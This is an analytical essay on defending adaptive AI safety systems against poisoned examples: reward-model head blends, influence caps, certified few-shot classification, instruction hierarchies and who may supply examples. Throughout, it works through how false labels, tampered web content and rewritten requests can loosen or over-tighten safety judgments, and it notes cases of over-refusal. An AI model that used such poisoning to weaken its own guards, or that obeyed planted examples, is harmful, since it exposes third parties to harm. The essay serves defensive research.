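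A safety system for an agent that learns from stored memories has to check whether those memories make the agent less safe or less useful. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task twice from the same starting point, once with a stored memory and once with a neutral version of it. The memory has made the agent less safe if an attack succeeds only with the original, and less useful if the agent completes a legitimate task only with the neutral version. The researchers use these comparisons to train a model that estimates both risks whenever the agent retrieves a memory, and a language model rewrites any memory that looks too risky. Because the method depends on having suitable tasks to learn from, it could still miss a narrow attack on a type of request that none of those tasks resembles.

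## Which limits on what can be learned hold against false examples?

ExpGuard must recognize a risky memory before it can act on it, and it will miss some. A developer can instead limit in advance what examples can change, so that safety doesn't depend on spotting the false ones. Some of these limits come with a proof that covers every possible set of examples, but each proof has conditions. Most of the limits also restrict honest suppliers.

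### Blends of fixed heads

HyRe personalizes a reward model by changing how much each of its fixed heads counts. Suppose that, for one harmful request, head *k* scores a refusal higher than a harmful answer by d_k points. The adapted model's margin in favor of the refusal is then:

D = Σ w_k d_k

HyRe's weights w_k are never negative and always add up to 1. If every d_k is at least *m*, then the margin D is at least Σ w_k m = *m*, whatever the weights are. So no number of false labels can make the model score the harmful answer higher. By the same argument, the adapted score of any response lies between the lowest and highest scores the heads give it.

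The proof fails if weights can be negative. If two heads score the refusal 2 and 3 points above the harmful answer, weights of 4 and −3, which also add up to 1, give a margin of 4 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −1. The blend then scores the harmful answer higher, although neither head does. The guarantee therefore covers HyRe and LoRe but not PReF, which allows negative weights.

A single permissive head also breaks the guarantee. The more strongly it favors the harmful answer, the less weight it needs to change the verdict. If the other heads favor the refusal by 2 points and this one favors the harmful answer by *a* points, the verdict changes once its weight exceeds 2/(2 + *a*). That is two-thirds of the total weight if *a* is 1, but only a sixth if *a* is 10.

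The heads that Lee and colleagues trained don't meet the condition. On each of the four RewardBench datasets of requests that a model should refuse, the gaps in accuracy between heads imply that the worst head chose the wrong response in more than half the pairs.

A developer could delete such heads before release. Having fewer heads does little harm to accuracy by itself. When Lee and colleagues kept a random 25 of the 100 heads, average accuracy with ten examples fell only from 93.4% to 93.0%. But deleting the permissive heads would also remove some of the variety that an honest operator needs to correct unnecessary refusals. Testing can also miss bad heads. A head that ranks the harmful answer higher on one request in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 requests.

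The heads can also all make the same error, since they share one network and learn from the same data. The proven limit then hurts the operator, because honest examples cannot correct an error that every head makes. Lee and colleagues found that reweighting did not improve results on four datasets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. They suspect that these datasets required behavior outside the heads' range. An operator who wants to moderate a new kind of abuse could have the same problem.

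### A cap on the examples' influence

If some permissive heads remain, a developer can limit how much weight examples can give them. HyRe puts no limit on how far repeated mistakes can reduce a head's weight. A capped version would count at most two more mistakes against any head than against the best one, so no head's weight could fall below e^(−2), or about 14%, of the best head's.

The figures that follow are illustrative calculations, not results from the HyRe paper. With 95 strict heads and 5 permissive ones, the permissive heads' share of the weight can't exceed:

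5 / (5 + 95e^(−2)) = 28%

The cap limits how much weight the permissive heads can gain, however many false labels an attacker submits. Without it, five false labels were enough to give those heads 89% of the weight. Raising HyRe's temperature only increases the number of labels an attacker needs.

The ceiling depends on how many heads are permissive, and would be 65% with 20 permissive heads instead of 5. Extreme scores also remain a problem. If the strict heads score the refusal 2 points higher, permissive heads with 28% of the weight can still change the verdict by scoring the harmful answer more than 5.1 points higher. A weighted vote, in which each head counts only toward the response it scores higher, would prevent this but discard the size of each head's score difference.

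The cap also limits honest users. With 100 heads and a cap of 2, a single head can hold at most 6.9% of the weight. In Lee and colleagues' uncapped system, the top head held 9.6% on average after 20 honest examples and exceeded 6.9% on four of the five safety datasets. Accuracy improved most where the weight was concentrated in a few heads, so the cap would interfere most where adaptation is most useful. A looser cap of 2.9 would let a single head hold up to 15.5% and still limit the five permissive heads to 49% combined, too little to win a weighted vote. But it would leave almost no room for error about the number of permissive heads.

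### Trusted examples

A developer can also add some of its own labeled examples to every update, and the supplier can't remove them. Suppose there are ten of these trusted examples, and the strict heads get them all right while the permissive heads get them all wrong. By the same kind of calculation, an attacker needs 13 false labels instead of 3 to give the permissive heads half of the weight.

Each anchor offsets only one false label, so an attacker who submits enough labels will still outweigh the anchors. Adding a cap solves this, provided it applies only to the supplier's examples. If those examples can shift the balance between heads by at most two mistakes, the permissive heads end up with about 0.002% of the weight, however many false labels the attacker submits. If the cap also covered the anchors, enough false labels would bring the permissive heads back to 28% of the weight.

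This combination effectively deletes the heads that fail the anchors, so how much it restricts honest users depends on which anchors the developer chooses. Anchors that every legitimate operator would agree on do little harm, but anchors about borderline medical questions would impose the developer's view on a hospital that has good reasons to disagree. Heads that are permissive only on topics without anchors keep their weight.

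*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops a general theory of learning from a few verified examples and many untrusted ones. It explains why an honest majority is normally necessary. If half of the examples are honest and the other half are what an honest person with a different standard would supply, the data fit both standards equally well, and no algorithm can tell which is right.

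An algorithm can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right, and then use the verified examples to choose among them. The number of verified examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The algorithm can produce such a list because false examples are either similar to the honest ones, and so do little damage, or different enough for it to separate them out.

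Verified examples don't fully make up for a small share of honest examples. When the honest share α is at most half, the error bound that Charikar and colleagues prove for estimating an average grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so cutting that share from 40% to 10% roughly doubles the bound. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) aims for more accurate lists of candidate estimates and describes the best accuracy achievable with verified examples as an open question.

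*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a guarantee closer to labeling. It covers rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and it holds even if most of the people supplying labels are hostile, as long as the others make random mistakes only at a limited rate.

These results hold only if some suppliers are honest. Charikar and colleagues point out that untrusted data can't help without some assumption about it. If one dishonest party supplies every untrusted example, the system can do no better than rely on its anchors alone.

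### How many false examples can a learner tolerate?

When a system has no trusted examples, the share of false ones limits its accuracy. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if the share of malicious examples is less than ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose rule A accepts questions about picking locks and rejects questions about drug doses, rule B does the reverse, and the two agree on everything else. If A is right, 10% of the honest examples labeled "acceptable" are about locks. An attacker replaces a share β of the acceptable examples with questions about drug doses. The learner then receives:

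- questions about locks, with a share of (1 − β) × 10%;
- questions about drug doses, with a share of β;
- questions on which the rules agree, which make up the rest.

If B is right, 10% of the honest acceptable examples are about drug doses, and the attacker inserts questions about locks. The two situations look the same when β = (1 − β) × 10%, which gives β = 1/11. In both, 9.1% of the acceptable examples are about locks, 9.1% are about drug doses and 81.8% are about something else. The attacker treats the examples labeled "unacceptable" the same way, so those don't help the learner tell the situations apart either. The learner has to guess, and if it picks the wrong rule, it will misjudge 10% of acceptable requests.

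Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, describe the share of false examples as essentially a lower bound on the error rate. No amount of data or computing power removes this limit. Purely random labeling mistakes are much less harmful, and for some kinds of rule, a learner can tolerate almost any rate of them below one half.

Getting close to the limit also takes a lot of data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* proves that a learner needs at least about ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Δ is the distance between the share of malicious examples and the limit, and *d* measures how rich the set of possible rules is. For ε = 10%, the first term is 40 when the share is five percentage points below the limit and 1,000 when it is one point below. A system that learns from ten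 examples can't get close to the limit, and a single false example is a tenth of its data.

Kearns and Li also found that a learner tolerates a smaller share of false examples when it sees only one kind of example. For rules that require a combination of features, such as "mentions a drug and asks for a dose", the tolerable share is below ε/(n − 1), where *n* is the number of features the rule can use. With 11 features and a target error of 10%, that limit is 1%. A learner that sees both kinds of example and can search through every possible rule tolerates up to ε/4, or 2.5%. A service such as Amazon's denied-topic filter would therefore be more likely to learn the wrong rule from a set containing false examples if it relied only on samples of phrases it should block.

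In Kearns and Li's basic model, chance decides which examples the attacker can replace, but a real attacker may be able to choose them. Blanc and colleagues show that this choice makes almost no difference to what efficient algorithms can achieve if they must work for any mix of requests. For algorithms designed around one known mix, the difference can be arbitrarily large, assuming that standard cryptography is secure.

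They also show that the difference is at most about a factor of two for algorithms whose result doesn't change when the same case is added with both labels. HyRe has this property, because every head gets exactly one of the two labels wrong. But the factor of two is useful only for an algorithm with a proven tolerance, and Lee and colleagues don't prove one for HyRe.

Kearns and Li's proof requires that the learner can choose between two rules that disagree. On requests where all of a system's heads agree, the attacker has no disagreement to exploit. Restricting the available rules can therefore give protection that no method of combining examples can, as long as the remaining rules are good.

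### Certified few-shot classification

An operator may care less about the average error rate than about whether false examples could have changed a particular verdict. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, provide a certificate for this. For each input, it gives the number of examples under each label that an attacker could replace with anything at all without changing the verdict. FCert works as follows:

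1. A frozen model converts the new input and every example into lists of numbers, and the system measures the distance from the input to each example.
2. For each label, the system discards the same number of largest and smallest distances and averages the rest.
3. It chooses the label with the smallest average.

With five examples per label, FCert by default discards the two smallest and two largest distances for each label and keeps only the median. Suppose a harmful request is at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the "unsafe" examples and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from the "safe" ones. The medians are 3 and 8, so the verdict is "unsafe." An attacker who replaces two examples under each label can raise the "unsafe" median to at most 5 and lower the "safe" median to no less than 6, so the verdict stays the same. An attacker who replaced three under a label would control its median, so FCert can never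 guarantee a verdict against more than two replacements out of five.

The certificate would be only one if the "safe" examples were at distances 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, because replacing two examples under each label could then bring the medians to 5 and 4 and reverse the verdict. Wang and colleagues prove that their certificates are as large as possible without further assumptions, because replacing one more example can always change the verdict or produce a tie.

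Honest users lost little in tests on three sets of images, where FCert was about as fast as standard methods and about as accurate with clean examples. Its guaranteed accuracy against any attack was higher than the standard methods' accuracy against one actual attack. It also did better than the alternatives at sorting newsgroup posts by topic. But the researchers did not test it on safety labels, where a harmful request and a harmless one may differ by only a few words. The distances to "safe" and "unsafe" examples would then overlap more, and many certificates would probably be zero.

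The certificate also holds only for a fixed input. A user who wants to get a harmful request past a filter can rewrite it to resemble the safe examples. Wang and colleagues leave for future work the case where an attacker controls both the examples and the input. Most importantly, the method needs an honest majority under every label. If one dishonest party supplies all five "safe" examples, discarding the extremes doesn't help.

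Voting can also provide a certificate. The system divides the examples into separate groups, learns a classifier from each group and takes a majority vote. If nine classifiers vote 7 to 2 for "unsafe," two false examples can change at most two votes, which leaves a majority of 5 to 4. However, each classifier learns from only a ninth of the examples, which is a serious disadvantage when there are few.

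Researchers are still extending this approach. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' internals to calculate how well such a vote withstands false labels in the worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts voting to generated text by treating each token choice as a classification.

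*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) applies voting to software that infers a program from examples of inputs and outputs. The guarantee assumes that a false example affects only its own group. If the software also takes the building blocks for its programs from the untrusted examples, one false example can affect several groups, and the guarantee no longer holds. Developers therefore have to fix the set of possible rules before the untrusted examples arrive, a condition they could easily overlook. HyRe's heads would meet this condition, but a system that writes new rules from each incident, as SED does, would not.

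### Learners trained on false feedback

Training can also teach a model to discount false feedback, although without a guarantee. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tested this with a small model that learns in context. The model repeatedly chose among five options and received a reward each time. An attacker could falsify each reward with 40% probability. The researchers trained the model and its attackers together, so that each adjusted to the other.

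The table shows regret, the reward lost over 500 choices compared with always choosing the best option. An adaptive attacker changes its tactics in response to the model's earlier choices, while a fixed one doesn't.

| Training | Honest feedback | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against attacks | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
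| Trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against fixed attackers worked well against new fixed attackers and did little harm when the feedback was honest, but it gave little protection against adaptive attackers. Training against adaptive attackers helped against both kinds. It also seems to have made the model worse at learning from honest feedback, although the margins of error are wide. Neither kind of training helped against random falsification.

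A developer who used this approach for a safety judgment would therefore have to predict what kind of attacker the system will face. The experiment also left most of the feedback honest, so it doesn't show what would happen if one dishonest person supplied all of it.

### Weights on named harms

HyRe's heads have no stated meaning, so a reviewer can't tell from the weights alone what has changed. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard with 28 adjustable weights that each have a stated meaning. Two small language models list the people a response to the user's request could affect, the ways it could harm or benefit them, and how likely, severe and immediate each effect would be. Each harmful effect raises a score by the product of the weights for its category, likelihood, severity and immediacy, and each benefit lowers the score. Sixteen of the weights are for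 categories of harmful action, such as violence, child harm and privacy violations.

The researchers fitted the weights to 500 labeled requests, half of them harmful, and kept every weight between 0 and 1. Because no weight can be negative, false examples can't make violence count in a request's favor, but they can make it stop counting against the request. Even ordinary training data brought some weights close to zero, including the one for unlikely harms.

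False examples can change the verdict without lowering a weight to zero. Suppose a request could lead to one violent effect that is likely, severe and immediate, and the weight for violence is 0.8. The request also has one benefit worth 0.076, about the relative importance of a benefit in the fitted model. The score is 0.724, and the guard classifies any request with a positive score as harmful. If false examples lower the weight for violence to 0.05, the score falls to −0.026 and the guard accepts the request.

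A minimum weight of 0.3 for violence would prevent this, but four such benefits would add up to 0.304 and outweigh the harm again. Long lists are normal in SafetyAnalyst, whose training data named more than ten affected people or groups per request on average, so limiting the weights doesn't stop a long list of benefits from changing the verdict.

The main advantage of named weights is that a reviewer can see the weight for child harm fall and ask why. Li and colleagues' guard was also accurate. Across six tests, it averaged 81.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed harms and false alarms. GPT-4 averaged 81.6, and WildGuard, the next best specialized guard, averaged 71.7. But Li and colleagues' guard was slow, taking about six seconds per request compared with 0.22 for WildGuard. Running the slower guard's two models in parallel would halve its time.

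Honest operators also lose some flexibility, because they can change how much privacy matters but can't add a category that the developer left out. A handful of examples may also be too few to set 28 weights reliably. Li and colleagues warn that people could steer such a system toward harmful or biased preferences. In their main tests, they included adversarial prompts but did not fit the weights to examples with false labels.

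### A floor that examples can't lower

A developer can limit the verdict directly by adding a fixed check that the examples never affect. The system accepts a request only if both the check and the adjusted judgment accept it, so false examples can't make it accept anything the check rejects. If the check misses 3% of a set of harmful requests, false labels can't raise the attack success rate on that set above 3%. An attacker who also disguises the requests may get more of them past the check, but the examples don't make that easier.

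The check has to be separate from the examples. They could sway a guard model that reads the whole prompt, so the check needs its own copy of the request without them. Retraining the check on cases that the adjusted system has collected would also expose it to false examples.

It is hard to decide how strict the floor should be. A floor that applies to every operator has to be narrow, because it can't reject anything a legitimate operator needs to allow. False examples can still loosen everything above it. A stricter floor stops more attacks, but it also prevents a medical service from giving the frank answers about drug doses that its patients need. A provider could set different floors for different operators, but someone would then have to decide which operators qualify for a lower one.

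The strictest version uses the developer's whole default standard as the floor, so examples can only add restrictions. This tighten-only rule also prevents operators from correcting unnecessary refusals, one of the main reasons to adjust a system.

Even when a rule allows examples only to make safety judgments stricter, false examples can make the system refuse legitimate requests, as Noor and Jiang's poisoned episode did with SED.

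How the developer implements the rule affects how quickly honest mistakes accumulate. If each update can only add restrictions to the previous version, mistakes are permanent. Suppose every update wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests that the system still accepts. After 50 updates, the system would refuse about 39% of the legitimate requests it originally accepted. A system that compares each new version with the original default has the same protection against loosening and can still delete a bad restriction.

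A developer can also set the opposite limit, a fixed list of legitimate requests that the system must always accept. Examples then affect only the cases between the two limits. An attacker could still block a legitimate subject that the list leaves out.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of fixed heads | Any reversal where every head prefers the refusal | Permissive heads, and errors that all heads share | Proof only |
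| Capped influence | A small minority of heads taking over, however many labels are false | Many permissive heads, or a few with extreme scores | Calculation only |
| Trusted examples with a cap on the supplier's | Takeover by heads that fail the trusted examples | Topics without trusted examples | Calculation, with proofs for simpler learning problems |
| Certified few-shot classification (Wang and colleagues) | Changes caused by a minority of false examples under each label | A dishonest majority, and rewritten requests | Proof, and tests on images and newsgroup posts |
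| Training on false feedback (Sasnauskas and colleagues) | Attacks like those in training | New kinds of attacker | Tests on simple choice and navigation tasks, no proof |
| Weights on named harms (Li and colleagues) | A harm counting in a request's favor | A harm counting for almost nothing | Tests with adversarial prompts but not false labels |
| Fixed floor | Acceptance of anything the fixed check rejects | The check's own mistakes, loosening above the floor and over-tightening | Proof only |
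| Tighten-only adjustment | Any loosening below the default | Denial of service | Proof against loosening; attackers over-tightened SED, a similar system |

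## Who should be allowed to supply the examples?

Suppose the operator of a cooking forum gives its assistant five posts about knives, all labeled "allowed." The assistant should judge later posts by the standard those examples set. If it finds the same labeled posts on a web page during a search, it should not judge by them, because the operator has a right to set the forum's standard and whoever wrote the page doesn't. Checking the labels for accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, since they may be accurate in both.

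### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full access to the system. They trained a model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and last the results of tools such as web searches.

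A lower-ranked instruction can still be valid if it fits the purpose of the higher-ranked ones. If an operator sets up a car-sales assistant, a user can ask it to speak Spanish but can't order it to sell a car for a dollar. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the operator. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

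This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attacks by up to 63% on the main tests and by more than 30% on jailbreaks, which the training data had left out. It also made the model more likely to refuse or ignore harmless requests on two tests built to resemble attacks.

### Is an example an instruction or data?

The hierarchy ranks instructions, but a post labeled "allowed" doesn't tell anyone to do anything. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) argue in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* that a message "is not inherently an instruction or data." Their example is an email that asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the message is data. If the user wants the assistant to answer them, it becomes a request for the release date, which conflicts with the operator's ban on sharing project details.

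They write I(C) for the set of all instructions in a context C, and define the active instructions as:

A(C) = I(C) \ {i ∈ I(C) : some j ∈ I(C) outranks i and conflicts with it}

In words, the model should follow every instruction except those that conflict with a higher-ranked one. The five posts on the web page contain no instruction, so they never enter I(C) and the formula has nothing to remove. They stay in the prompt as data, so a model could resolve every conflict between instructions correctly and still learn a stranger's standard from them. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, recorded decisions similarly shifted approvals despite written criteria.

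A rule about influence would cover such examples better than a rule about instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the instruction hierarchy to "no write up," a computer security principle that stops less trusted sources from altering more trusted material. If this principle were applied to examples, a web page could inform an answer about knives but could not change the standard for judging posts about them.

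OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contained a similar rule: lower-level content, including the assistant's own earlier messages, should not influence how the assistant interprets higher-level principles. Following this rule would prevent many-shot jailbreaking, since the invented replies in such a prompt have no authority. But a model can learn from examples in its context without first deciding whether they have authority.

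Models don't reliably follow the hierarchy even for plain instructions. *Control Illusion* (2025) reported that they failed to do so when instructions conflicted over simple formatting. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favored the operator's message, some favored the user's, and for others the position made no difference. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's tests, the operator required English and the user asked for French. Google's Gemma 4 31B obeyed the operator 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when there were eight exchanges between them.

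When asked directly, the same model detected the conflict almost every time, so Kariyappa and Suh added a separate monitoring step. On GPT-5.3, this step reduced violations by 86% under fixed attacks but by only 45% under attacks that adapted to it.

These experiments tested competing instructions, and labeled examples may be harder to police. An operator would do better to enforce authority in the software around the model, because that software can check who submitted an example before the model reads it. Membrane takes this approach by giving unvetted entries low weight.

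### What OpenAI and Anthropic let others adjust

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and now organizes it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. The table describes the chain's levels, using "operator" for what OpenAI calls a developer.

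| Level | Who sets the rules | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI |
| Operator | Operators, with some defaults from the Spec | Operators, explicitly |
| User | Users, with some defaults from the Spec | Users and operators, explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults in the Spec | Users and operators, explicitly or through context |

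Under the 2025 text, web pages, tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own messages had no authority unless someone higher up delegated it to them. For example, an operator who told the assistant to follow a moderation handbook on a website would delegate authority to that website.

Labeled examples given without an instruction are implicit context, so under this scheme they should change only guidelines. An operator who wants the examples to change a stronger default has to tell the model explicitly to judge by them.

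Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how the 2026 revision adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Remembered chats can serve as adaptation examples that the user never chose to supply. According to Mowshowitz, under this guidance the model should not generalize too far from this history or let it override the details of a request.

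Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules remain adjustable, with firm limits where OpenAI considers them necessary to protect people. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec's red lines, which include helping to create biological or nuclear weapons, are unchanged.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also divides authority among three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the users. Anthropic can add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and jailbreaks, but they should never conflict with the constitution. Fortune (2026) reports that some constraints are absolute, including one against giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. According to *Claude's New Constitution*, a blog post for engineers, operators can change Claude's tone, restrict it to a subject such as coding,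 or permit explicit content on suitable platforms.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. That emphasis gives Claude more room to consider why someone supplied a set of examples, but also makes it harder for an operator to predict what the examples will change.

OpenAI lets the operator write the entire policy that gpt-oss-safeguard applies. It also released the weights under a license that lets anyone modify and deploy them. A usage policy still applies, but an operator who runs the model on its own computers receives no system messages from OpenAI, so any fixed minimum standard has to come from the operator or from the model's training.

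### How much should suppliers be able to change?

People disagree about swearing, sex, gambling and politics, and a provider that allowed no adjustment would impose one answer on all of them. OpenAI made this argument in March 2026, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." A community that can't change the default also has little recourse, since it didn't elect the company.

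Central standards are not neutral either. Yuval Shany credits Anthropic's constitution with a real contribution to transparency, but notes that it generally puts the company's interests ahead of those of operators and users (article excerpted in University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

OpenAI's 2025 Spec also argued for trusting operators on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers. This is plausible, because a customer whose bank's assistant refuses ordinary questions can change banks. But the argument doesn't apply to operators who loosen the rules too much. Someone whose stalker gets help from a loosened assistant was never the operator's customer, so they have no business to withdraw, and permissive rules may even attract customers.

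The best argument for narrow adjustment is that a supplier's examples can harm people who never agreed to them. The chain of command gives those people no authority. This means the assistant doesn't have to follow instructions on a stranger's web page, but it also means the people affected can't object to a standard that endangers them. They depend on the provider's fixed rules and on the model's own consideration for others.

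### Should people control only the judgments that affect them?

The two arguments are strongest in different places, which suggests a compromise: a person's examples may change only judgments that affect that person.

The rule works well for a user's taste in blunt language. A user who labels blunt answers as better gets blunter answers, and nobody else's assistant changes. But if the user then asks for help with an email, the wording may offend its recipient. The rule therefore has to mean something like "affects nobody else seriously," and someone has to decide what is serious.

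The examples can also change more than the user intended. Suppose that in the earlier illustration of a reward model with 95 strict heads and 5 permissive ones, the permissive heads also prefer blunt answers and the strict heads prefer polite ones. Five honest labels favoring bluntness would then give the permissive heads 89% of the weight, just as five false safety labels did. An operator therefore has to apply the rule based on which judgments change, whatever the examples are about. The simplest way to do this is to use separate models for style and safety.

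Only the user sees the answer to a request for weapons information, but other people could die because of it, so the user's examples should not loosen the safety judgment. For biological weapons, both companies' fixed limits already prevent such loosening.

The rule is too strict for less extreme requests. A nurse's question about drug doses affects patients, and a hunter's question about ammunition affects anyone nearby. Read literally, the rule would stop the nurse and the hunter from correcting an unnecessary refusal. A hospital could reasonably supply the examples for its nurses, since it trains them and patients can hold it responsible for mistakes. Its authority would come from that accountability, because its examples also affect other people.

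Every example supplied to a shared moderation filter affects everyone who posts or reads on the platform, so a literal reading would bar everyone, including the moderators, from supplying them, and the filter could never change. Letting the majority decide is not a good substitute, because a large group could label a smaller group's ordinary posts as abuse.

The platform could instead separate personal filters from the shared one. Each user's examples would determine which posts to hide from that user's own feed, in addition to those the shared filter removes. Examples for the shared filter would come only from moderators who follow a published policy, and people whose posts it removes could appeal. Users could still report mistakes for review, but their reports would not change the filter by themselves.

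The compromise is a good default for users' own examples. For judgments that affect others, whoever supplies the examples needs authority from another source, such as a professional duty or a process that the affected people can challenge.

### Records, review and deletion

Limits on who may supply examples are hard to enforce if nobody can tell where an example came from. The 2025 Model Spec had a relevant approach to record-keeping, though for agents' actions rather than examples. An agent and its user had to agree on the scope of a task, and OpenAI suggested recording it in fields such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new one.

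A record for an adaptation example could list who supplied it, where the text came from, whose judgments it may change, who approved it and when it expires. Keeping HyRe's examples and weights, as Lee and colleagues advise, would also let an auditor reconstruct past verdicts.

An operator can also log the reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard returns with each verdict. TechInformed calls this reasoning auditable, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated reasoning among the models' safety challenges. An auditor also needs the exact policy and examples that the model received.

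The amount of review should depend on how many people an example can affect. A user's preference for short answers needs no review, but someone other than the supplier should review an example for a shared filter. The reviewer has to look at the examples together to tell whether the set is one-sided.

Providers face the same question about their own standards. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes to the constitution. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report that companies have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

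Expiry dates work better for examples that loosen a judgment than for those that tighten it. When a loosening example expires, the system returns to its stricter default, and the supplier can renew the example if it is still needed. When a tightening example expires, an old attack may start working again. But keeping every tightening example forever would let unnecessary refusals accumulate, so operators should have these examples reviewed on a schedule instead of letting them expire automatically.

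Deleting an example may not delete what the system learned from it, whether that is stored in retrained weights or, in systems like SED, in written rules. An operator can undo the damage from a harmful example only if the log links each rule to the episodes it came from.

Deletion can also conflict with auditing. Someone who reported a threatening message may want the operator to erase it. The operator could erase the text and keep the label, date and supplier, but then nobody could check whether the label was right.

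### What identity checks can settle

An identity check can confirm that an account belongs to a licensed hospital or an adult. It also makes it harder for one person to pose as fifty suppliers, which matters for any method that relies on most suppliers being honest. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the operator can identify and remove that supplier's other examples.

Verifying a supplier's identity can't show that the labels are honest or that the supplier wrote them. A verified employee may paste in examples from a web page without reading them closely. An attacker can also tamper with a genuine source. In one of the illustrations in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered. Confirming that the wiki belongs to the company would not reveal the tampering. OpenAI's preferred response is for the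 assistant to point out the suspicious instructions and ask the user before acting.

The labels on messages identify people even less reliably. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that a model used through its API can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the operator. The "user" label also served as a catch-all for data that an operator wanted to give the model, so a message with that label might come from a customer, the operator's own software or a document that a stranger wrote.

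Identity checks also burden honest people. Someone asking about drug use or an abusive partner may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and couldn't do so while correcting an overcautious assistant if every adjustment required identification. An operator could let users adjust style anonymously, asking for identification only when their examples would loosen a judgment that affects other people.
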